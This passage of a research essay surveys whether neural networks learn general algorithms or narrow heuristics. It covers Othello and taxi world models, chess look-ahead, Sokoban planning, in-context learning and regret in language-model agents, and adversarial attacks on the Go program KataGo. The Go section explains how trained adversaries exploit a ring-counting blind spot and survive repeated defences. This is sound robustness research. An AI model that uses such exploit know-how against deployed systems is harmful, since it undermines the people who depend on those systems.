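The strange map from 2024 was therefore a poor guide to what this network contains. But when Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measure to the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read its position at only 12.7% of intersections, and it completed none of the rides in their detour test. The two networks learned the same city from different kinds of ride, and only the one trained on wandering rides acquired a usable map. Design also matters, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while making the layers wider hardly helped.

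### Orbits without gravity

A network can represent the state of the world and still not rely on that representation when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an inductive bias probe, which measures how a trained network generalizes from a small amount of new data.

Researchers tested whether a transformer trained to predict a walker's steps along a line of five positions generalizes by position. The walker starts at the left end, so "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled walks, and looked at its labels for other walks. They repeated this with many random labellings. A network that generalizes by position should always give the same label to walks that end in the same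 place, and should often give different labels to walks that end in different places. The transformer's predicted steps were all legal, but it scored only 0.48 on the first requirement, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the masses of the planet and the sun, divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's force predictions for our solar system were poor, even after training on 1% of the true forces.

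The researchers next trained the transformer on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is the mass of one of the two bodies. Three of the five did not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks.

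The test is hard because the network had to predict the force from coordinates alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the coordinates contain very little information about that mass, since a heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same speed follow almost the same path around a sun. The coordinates do contain the distance, though, so a network that used Newton's law should at least have predicted forces that fall with the square of the distance. The formula search also returns a formula even for predictions that follow no law. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law, but weak evidence that it contains five laws of its own.

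The original training did not require the transformer to learn about forces. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their geometry before Newton explained them, and a network can do the same. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which a network did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the transformer's failure as still unclear.

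The Othello results suggest that such networks instead learn about as much of the board as their task requires. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network further to reproduce the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network similarly has like patterns for intersections with the same possible turns. They regard this as useful, because a network that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn.

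### Looking ahead in chess

A model of a board or a map describes only the present. Evidence that a network works out future moves would be stronger evidence against the heuristics account, because a search through possible moves can solve positions unlike any in the training data.

The best-known evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network chooses a move in a single pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not, because simple rules are least likely to be enough for these.

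A probe on the network's internal state could predict the destination square of the third move, which the network makes after its own first move and the opponent's reply. The probe was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, replacing the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added or removed. Patching the third move's destination square reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching other squares had much smaller effects, except for the altered square and the first move's destination.

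They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. When they cut this one link, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just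 moved, and in some other types of position no single head mattered much. Look-ahead in this network may therefore consist of several specialized mechanisms.

Even when the look-ahead works, it does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tracked the network's preferred move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared in an earlier layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead in these puzzles were similar to those in puzzles the network solved. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

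The correct moves were mostly sacrifices, and the final layers replaced them with quieter ones. When the researchers changed the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network then failed some it had solved before. Leela's training targets would have favoured the correct moves in the lost puzzles, so the training objective did not cause the errors. A general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, overrode a calculation that had produced the correct move. Researchers therefore can't predict what a network will do just by finding an algorithm inside it.

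Chess is also unusually favourable to look-ahead. Leela's network learns to imitate the choices of a search program, so training rewards it directly for predicting what the search will find.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. The worker cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network with 1.29 million weights learned the game from rewards alone, without a planning procedure or a description of the rules. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the network forms plans by a method similar to searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once, and that these plans affect its actions.

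Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe to predict the direction in which a box would leave each square. It identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When the researchers altered the network's internal state so that the probe predicted a different direction, the box went that way in 49% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, they could redirect the box in at least one way that did not obviously ruin the puzzle.

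The network's plans improve with time. When the researchers ran it for six extra steps before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels. Without the extra steps, the worker sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, and the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. The extra steps removed about 75% of these early circles. Fixed responses to the current position would not improve with extra time.

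The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network has separate grids of activity for each direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go in that direction. Some weights start short paths next to boxes and targets. Others extend a path one square at a time, usually straight ahead and sometimes around a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last steps so that another path can replace it. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory of the 59 grids that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of those grids cut it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for erasing 37 other grids.

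Each of these steps is as simple as Othello-GPT's rule about A4, but the Sokoban network applies the same steps at every square and repeats them many times, so they can build a path that never occurred in training. This is an algorithm in the same sense that column addition is. The network's design makes the repetition easy, since it uses the same weights at every square and runs its three layers three times for each move. Othello-GPT runs each layer once and doesn't share weights across squares.

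The procedure also works to some extent on boards larger than those used in training. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes. After the researchers replaced its final part, which could accept only that size, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training. On simple zig-zag corridors, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 on. In the later work, the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. The steps it had learned were still correct, but the signal had been too weak to maintain a long path.

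Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network calculates a value for each complete plan and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. The later account describes competing paths and a form of backtracking, which is closer to search but still involves no explicit comparison of finished plans.

Even a full search procedure would not make the network a general learner. Its path-extending weights encode what happens when the worker pushes a box, and they stay fixed after training. If the worker could also pull boxes, many new solutions would become possible, but the network would presumably still plan only with pushes. None of these studies tested whether it could learn such a change from experience.

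## Whether trained networks learn within their context

A network's fixed weights may carry out a learning procedure. If gradient descent produced a broad one, the finished network could be a general learner even though it was trained on a limited range of tasks. The procedure might work outside that range, just as column addition works on longer numbers than those used to teach it.

A correct answer after a few examples is weak evidence that a network has a learning procedure, because it may only have recognized a rule it already knew. To tell the two apart, researchers use small artificial tasks for which they can calculate how a system would answer if it only recognized tasks and how it would answer if it learned them.

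### Training on many short tasks

Suppose a trainer picks a coin for each episode, with every bias equally likely, and a network has to predict each flip from the earlier ones. The rule with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian estimate, which puts the probability of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, or 0.6 after two heads in three flips. Training lowers the average loss, so it should push a network with a memory towards this rule. The network can follow the rule with fixed weights by keeping the counts in its memory.

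In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, using 14 tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin and four were games with two levers. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to the optimal ones.

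They also fitted a translation between each network's memory and the records that an optimal agent would keep. Translating the network's memory into the optimal records worked well, but the reverse did not always work, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, an optimal agent has the same record after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may store the two differently. In the lever games, even untrained networks often had memories that translated about as well, because a large random network retains traces of all its past inputs. The near-optimal behaviour is therefore better evidence of learning than the contents of the memory.

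What the networks learn in context depends on the tasks they trained on. If every coin in training had a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of heads, with both equally likely, the optimal predicted probability of heads after two heads in three flips would be 0.82. For a fair coin, the same rule predicts about 0.9 whenever heads lead by two or more and about 0.1 whenever tails do, no matter how many flips there have been. A network that follows this rule can accurately identify which of the two biases a coin has, but it cannot learn a different bias.

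*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes agents given ordinary training on many tasks as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. Agents trained with the paper's modified procedure act differently when they lack knowledge. Infra-Bayesian caution is one kind of sensitivity to ambiguity, so these results suggest that ordinary training would not produce it.

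### Beliefs inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for similar records inside transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state.

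In one of their examples, a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who arrives at an unknown point starts with a belief of one third in each of the three positions. An observer who then sees 0 and 1 knows that the random bit comes next, because if the 0 had been the random bit, another 0 would have followed. An observer who instead sees 1 and 0 should think the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0, but the first can be certain that the symbol after it is 0, while the second should give that a 25% chance. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two beliefs even though they lead to the same next prediction.

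The main experiment used a model with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. Each state has a 90% chance of persisting at each step and emits its own letter about 77% of the time. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. When an ideal observer updates on every possible sequence, the resulting points form a fractal.

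Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear probe to map the 64 numbers in the network's final internal state to the three probabilities. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe put every point near the middle of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

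In a second process, two random bits come first and the third bit is 1 only if they differ. An ideal observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this process, many of which give the same next prediction. The probe recovered these beliefs from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs correlated much more strongly with the true distances (an R² of 0.95) than with differences in the next prediction (0.31), so the network kept information that it would need only later.

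The experiments did not test whether the network uses these beliefs, though a follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), describes an algorithm by which attention could update them. The processes also had only three to five states and two or three symbols. For a board game or a language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the network's internal state, so the network could hold them only in compressed form.

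The main limitation for the question of general learning is that each transformer was trained on a single process. It learned the process during training, so within its context it only had to work out the process's current state. An observer of a new process would also have to learn the states and their probabilities.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks to see when a transformer would learn new ones. In the simplest version, each task is a slope w. The network sees pairs of numbers x and y, where y is w times x plus noise, and has to predict y for a new x.

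Suppose that the training tasks had only two slopes, 0.5 and −1, and that the noise has a variance of 0.25. A new task has a slope of 2, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). A system that only recognizes tasks compares the examples with its two stored slopes, finds that 0.5 fits better, and predicts with 0.5 however many examples follow. A system that learns slopes can use ridge regression, which estimates

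w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25) = 10 / 5.25 ≈ 1.90

and gets closer to 2 as examples accumulate. On the two training tasks, though, the first system is better because it needs fewer examples.

In the experiments, each task had eight slopes, and the network saw up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the recognizing system, and so did badly on new tasks. Between 64 and 16,384 tasks, it fell between the recognizing system and ridge regression, and more training moved it toward the recognizing system. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks moved it toward ridge regression. It then solved new tasks about as well as possible, although memorizing the training tasks would have given a lower training loss.

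Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network only seemed to learn new tasks because it had stored the old ones imprecisely. They blurred the recognizing system's stored tasks by whatever amount gave the best results on new ones, and the network still did better than that system. They also found that the threshold only roughly doubled when they doubled the number of slopes, from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of slopes. These results are strong evidence of a real learning procedure. However, the new tasks were all linear regressions, so the procedure is general only over slopes.

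Gibson's team traced the two kinds of solution to different parts of the same small transformer, which either memorized Markov chains or counted transitions. When the network counts, its first layer marks each position with the state before it. The second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off which states came next. Researchers call this circuit an induction head. When the network memorizes, it averages over the whole sequence to build a compact description of the chain, which later layers use to retrieve the stored probabilities. Gibson's team also found simpler versions of both that use only how often each state occurs.

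### A solution that can fade

The general solution often comes first and disappears later. Wurgaft's group explains this with a formula for the odds, after N training steps, that a network uses the memorizing solution:

log odds = γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK measures how much more complex that solution is. The constants γ and α, with α between 0 and 1, describe how fast evidence from training accumulates. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network prefers the simpler, general solution. The first term keeps growing, and the two solutions are equally likely at

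N = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1 / (1 − α)).

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK makes the general solution last four times as long. Training on more tasks delays the switch to the memorizing solution because it makes that solution more complex and reduces its advantage. After fitting three constants to networks from 11 training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs on regression tasks with an average R² of 0.97. Networks with wider layers memorized more, which is consistent with larger networks having a smaller penalty for complexity.

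These results conflict with part of the earlier work. Raventós and colleagues saw networks above the threshold move only towards the general solution, while Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. The Markov-chain networks seemed to keep the general solution once there were too many chains to store, so the drift may be real but stop mattering when there are more tasks than a network can memorize.

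Two other papers find similar histories. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives from first principles that, above a threshold of diversity, a network trained on documents about many topics first learns from context and later specialises in those topics. More topics lengthen the period between the two, because specialising takes a certain number of training tokens for each parameter of the process that generates the data. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that ended with a mixture of the two strategies, which competed but also shared parts of their circuits and helped each other form.

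The general solution in these experiments therefore does learn, but further training may replace it. How this applies to large language models is uncertain, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text. The enormous variety in these models' training data favours general solutions, but their enormous capacity favours memorizing.

### Whether the learning is Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call their network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the optimal Bayesian system, with the actual training tasks as its prior, would memorize those tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior over all possible slopes, and that a network biased toward simple solutions can reasonably end up using it. The two groups agree about what the network computes and disagree mostly about which prior to judge it by.

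A more direct test uses a property that every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information) must have. Its current prediction equals the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. In the coin example, the estimate after two heads in three flips is 0.6. By that estimate, the next flip has a 0.6 chance of being heads, which would raise the estimate to 4/6, and a 0.4 chance of being tails, which would lower it to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. If the average were 0.7, the estimate would be expected to rise after the next flip, so it should already be higher.

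Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires, and found violations. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

This is good evidence against the strict claim that networks are exactly Bayesian, but weaker evidence that they don't learn within their context. A predictor that gives recent flips slightly too much weight breaks the martingale property, but it can still estimate every coin's bias closely. The general-learner account requires low regret, which an imperfect Bayesian predictor may achieve.

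### Measured regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret in the expert-advice setting, where the learner finds out after each round how every option would have done. They tested whether total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero. Language models met this standard on a large share of the loss sequences, including some that changed arbitrarily over time. Park, Liu and colleagues explain this by showing that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on the choices of human decision-makers behaves like a known algorithm with a regret guarantee. The algorithm adds random noise to each option's record and picks the option that then looks best.

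Park and colleagues also found simple sequences on which GPT-4 did not meet the standard. These cases rule out a regret guarantee for GPT-4, however well it did on other sequences. They then trained transformers on a loss that directly penalizes regret, which helped on the difficult sequences, and proved that minimizing this loss can lead a one-layer network to a known no-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) cites later work in which further training on regret also helped language models adapt. Trainers may therefore be able to add the guarantee on purpose, but this is a weaker claim than that every capable network has it.

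Learning is harder when the agent sees only the result of its own choice, as the bird does. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had language models choose among five levers, one of which paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best lever for the rest of the run in more than 60% of 500-round runs. A greedy rule that tries each lever once and then always picks the one with the best record fails in the same way in at least a third of games.

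Only one of the tested combinations of model and prompt explored well. In it, GPT-4 received a hint to explore, an instruction to reason in writing, and a table of each lever's average reward that a separate program kept up to date. GPT-4's rewards were then close to those of Thompson sampling, the version of posterior sampling used for levers. The same setup without the table failed. GPT-4 could therefore act sensibly on a summary of the evidence but did not reliably keep one itself, and part of the learning took place outside the network.

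Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, do better. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that they explored about as much as people when payoffs were stable, but adapted less well than people when payoffs drifted. The models' ranking also changed with the game. In the two-lever game, OpenAI's o3-mini (with little reasoning) had an average total regret of 11.9 and DeepSeek-R1 had 14.0. In the four-lever game, o3-mini's regret was about 3,060 and R1's was about 1,530.

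More reasoning has not removed the advantage of a good algorithm. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) presents an agent that uses a language model for each step of posterior sampling, and compares it with other agent designs on tasks including a combination lock and the word game Wordle. Switching to DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent, but the best of the other designs running on R1 was not significantly better than the posterior-sampling agent running on the weaker GPT-4o.

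Keeping notes also helps, as a table of averages did for GPT-4. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) measured DeepSeek-V3's regret over 100 rounds against the best of several fixed experts. Under three different patterns of expert reliability, the model had lower regret when the prompt told it to keep notes than it had without notes. Its regret with notes was also lower than that of simple rules that remember only recent feedback.

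### Labels that mislead

The names of the options can affect a language model's choices more than the rewards do. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave language models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the neutral version, the options had random strings as names. In others, they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matching the rewards or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows total regret when the options were fields to farm and the rewards had no noise, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst). Random choice would give 0.5.

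| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less, had a regret of 0.15. Qwen and Gemini matched it with random names, so they can explore when the names give no hints about the rewards. With the ranks swapped, Qwen did much worse than random choice. The rewards never varied, so trying each field once would have been enough to find the best. The ranks had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task when misleading labels drew on general knowledge about clothing.

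All three models explored more when the rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against a scale learned from their training text, on which a positive number looks like success. A model that tries "Highest" and gets 25 may therefore stop exploring.

A Bayesian could defend this behaviour, like the fixed rule in the two-action game, because something labelled "Highest" in ordinary text usually is the highest. But this is average-case competence, and the prior is so strong that a few rounds of evidence hardly change it. A worst-case guarantee over all three-option games would have to cover the mislabelled ones too. These models are fairly small, and more capable ones might come closer to such a guarantee, given Gemini's steadier results.

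### A universal inducer or many circuits

In a 2025 online exchange about what kind of learner pretraining produces, one commenter argued that pretraining already finds a system that does induction in context. The commenter placed this system somewhere between Solomonoff induction with a good prior and logical induction, which also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. If this is right, a language model approximates a universal learner and is limited mainly by its size.

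Abram Demski, who works on theories of agency, did not think that current language models approximate either kind of induction. Demski pictures a pretrained model as the circuits that remain after updating a prior over circuits on the training data. These circuits do some induction of their own, but its biases are hard to describe, and Demski expects it to be far more limited by computation than Solomonoff induction is. Demski also objected to calling the result a mesa-optimizer (an optimizer that training creates inside a model), because predicting well need not involve pursuing goals. The commenter accepted "mesa-induction" instead.

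Kosoy replied to a different part of the comment, which suggested that a practical version of infra-Bayesianism would be a change in how companies train language models. Kosoy does not consider safer language-model agents a promising route to aligned AI, and thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approach to take. The reply therefore does not show whether Kosoy thinks pretraining produces a universal learner.

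The small transformers fit Demski's picture better. Each learned a procedure suited to its own family of tasks, such as ridge regression for slopes or counting for Markov chains. But each trained on only one family, so its training didn't favor learning anything broader.

The commenter's view also has some experimental support. Solomonoff's universal distribution favours the outputs of short programs, and language models reportedly predict data drawn from it reasonably well without further training. Pretraining on a similar task also reportedly improves the prediction of ordinary text. But many short programs print simple repeating patterns, which a network could predict with an induction head. Testing models on outputs that take several steps of computation to predict would better distinguish the two views.

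## How capable systems perform on shifted and adversarial tests

Researchers can control everything in a small transformer's training, but the dispute is about systems that everyone agrees are capable. These now exist in Go, mathematics and theoretical physics. Go programs stronger than any human lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat. Language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics but still misread pictures.

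### A weak strategy that beats strong Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, a free program first developed by David Wu, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

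Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and later the strongest version with increasing amounts of search. The researchers could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. Training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

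At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. At ten million visits a move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

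The adversary can be treated as an environment. The best player against it wins nearly every game, since even amateurs beat it, but KataGo won about 3%. If a loss counts as 1 and a win as 0, KataGo's regret is about 0.97, close to the maximum. So KataGo has no useful worst-case guarantee against all Go opponents, or even against those weaker than an amateur. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

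Wu has also proposed a mechanism, in a discussion under the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point can pass information only to its neighbours. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to take the count from one side, add its own liberties and pass the total to the other. This works on a group that branches like a tree, because no message can return to where it started. On a ring, a message can travel round and count the same liberties again. If a ring has two liberties left, three trips round would give a count of six, and a group in great danger would look safe.

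Wu supported the idea by editing positions. When the ring had a gap, KataGo no longer misjudged the position, even though the stones inside were still surrounded. Other independently trained programs misjudged rings too. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main idea was right, though nobody had found this counting rule inside the network.

If Wu is right, KataGo counts liberties with a heuristic in the strict sense, one that works on tree-shaped groups and fails on large rings. A correct procedure would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which would take more of the network's capacity. Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Losing all of those games would lower KataGo's overall win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The drop would be even smaller in games against itself, because the opponent has the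 same blind spot and may not exploit it.

The flaw can be exploited across many different games. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead that would let a human professional beat anyone. The trained adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. Those rates are low, but a weak amateur playing normally would win almost none.

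### Attempts to repair the flaw

If the heuristics account is right, an attacker will keep finding similar gaps after each repair. Wang and colleagues had already seen something like this. Their first adversary beat KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early, so they added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing so. That adversary then lost all 1,000 games, but they found the ring strategy by attacking the repaired program.

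In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. A network from May 2023, searching only 32 visits a move, won all 50 of its games against the original ring adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and the adversary won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 visits a move, again with a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was more of the same training on hand-picked positions. The second was nine rounds of training the defender against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the defender. The third was replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. New or retrained adversaries beat all three, and every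 win rate in the table comes from a ring attack.

| Defence | Visits a move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

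The defences helped. With a moderate amount of search, the defender from the arms race could usually beat every adversary it had trained against, and the new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games when the network searched 65,536 visits. Attacks therefore took more computing after the repairs, but still much less than the defence, and the newly trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the defender's computing.

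The transformer's defeat weakens part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer does not have to pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour. The rarity of rings in training could still explain the failures of both types of network. In a comment under a forum post also called *Beyond the Board*, Wu argued that skill at ordinary capturing races does not carry over well enough to races that involve rings. Rings vary in size, in the stones they enclose and in how many liberties each group has, which allows an enormous number of combinations. Each adversary probably exploits only the first one or two weak combinations it finds. These attacks differ only slightly to people, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation.

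Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One adversary used this to win 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's estimates for such positions did not change with the version of the rule in force, although the network receives information about the rule. Wu guesses that the network learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. If so, this is again a heuristic that is right in nearly every training game and wrong in the case an attacker looks for.

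*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a later network that mixes the two types of layer, plays better overall and handles rings better. A harder test would be to train a new adversary against it, since each earlier defence also held against the attacks it was built for.

Strong programs for other games can also be vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit them. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against such an opponent, though the comparison used only one training run for each. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained exploiters beat one kind of fighting-game agent in 91% to 96% of games. Training against a varied league of opponents made agents harder to exploit.

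### A human under similar conditions

Nobody can train an adversary for millions of games against a frozen copy of a human player, so people may have weaknesses that no one has found. A match in July 2026 offers a partial comparison. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Shin chose the handicap because humans cannot beat the program in an even game.

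In the first game, KataGo answered in a corner with a move that human players seldom choose. Shin thought the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made a month of preparation useless, as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin lost that game but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, by playing calmly and avoiding fights, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

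A change of conditions can also make the best human player's preparation fail abruptly, and both accounts allow for that. The general-learner account predicts the recovery within a few days, but the evidence is thin because the match had only three games and Shin doubted that he could win consistently at that handicap. KataGo's weights, by contrast, stay fixed between games, so it can recover only when its developers retrain it, and then mainly against the variants in the new training data. As a defence, Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an adversary is learning to exploit it, which would make the program learn during play.

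Supporters of the general-learner account can fairly reply that KataGo knows only one game, so it isn't the kind of capable system they mean. But the account then has to rely on breadth. Go has simple rules and a small choice of moves, and KataGo trains entirely on games against an opponent. If superhuman strength does not bring low regret against every opponent even in this setting, strength alone cannot be the reason to expect such a guarantee.

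### Altered problems and long solutions

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple tested whether language models solve school mathematics problems or only recognise them. They turned word problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers without changing the method of solution. In some versions they added an irrelevant remark. For example, a problem might ask how many apples a farmer picked over three days and mention that five of them were small. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse with the irrelevant remark.

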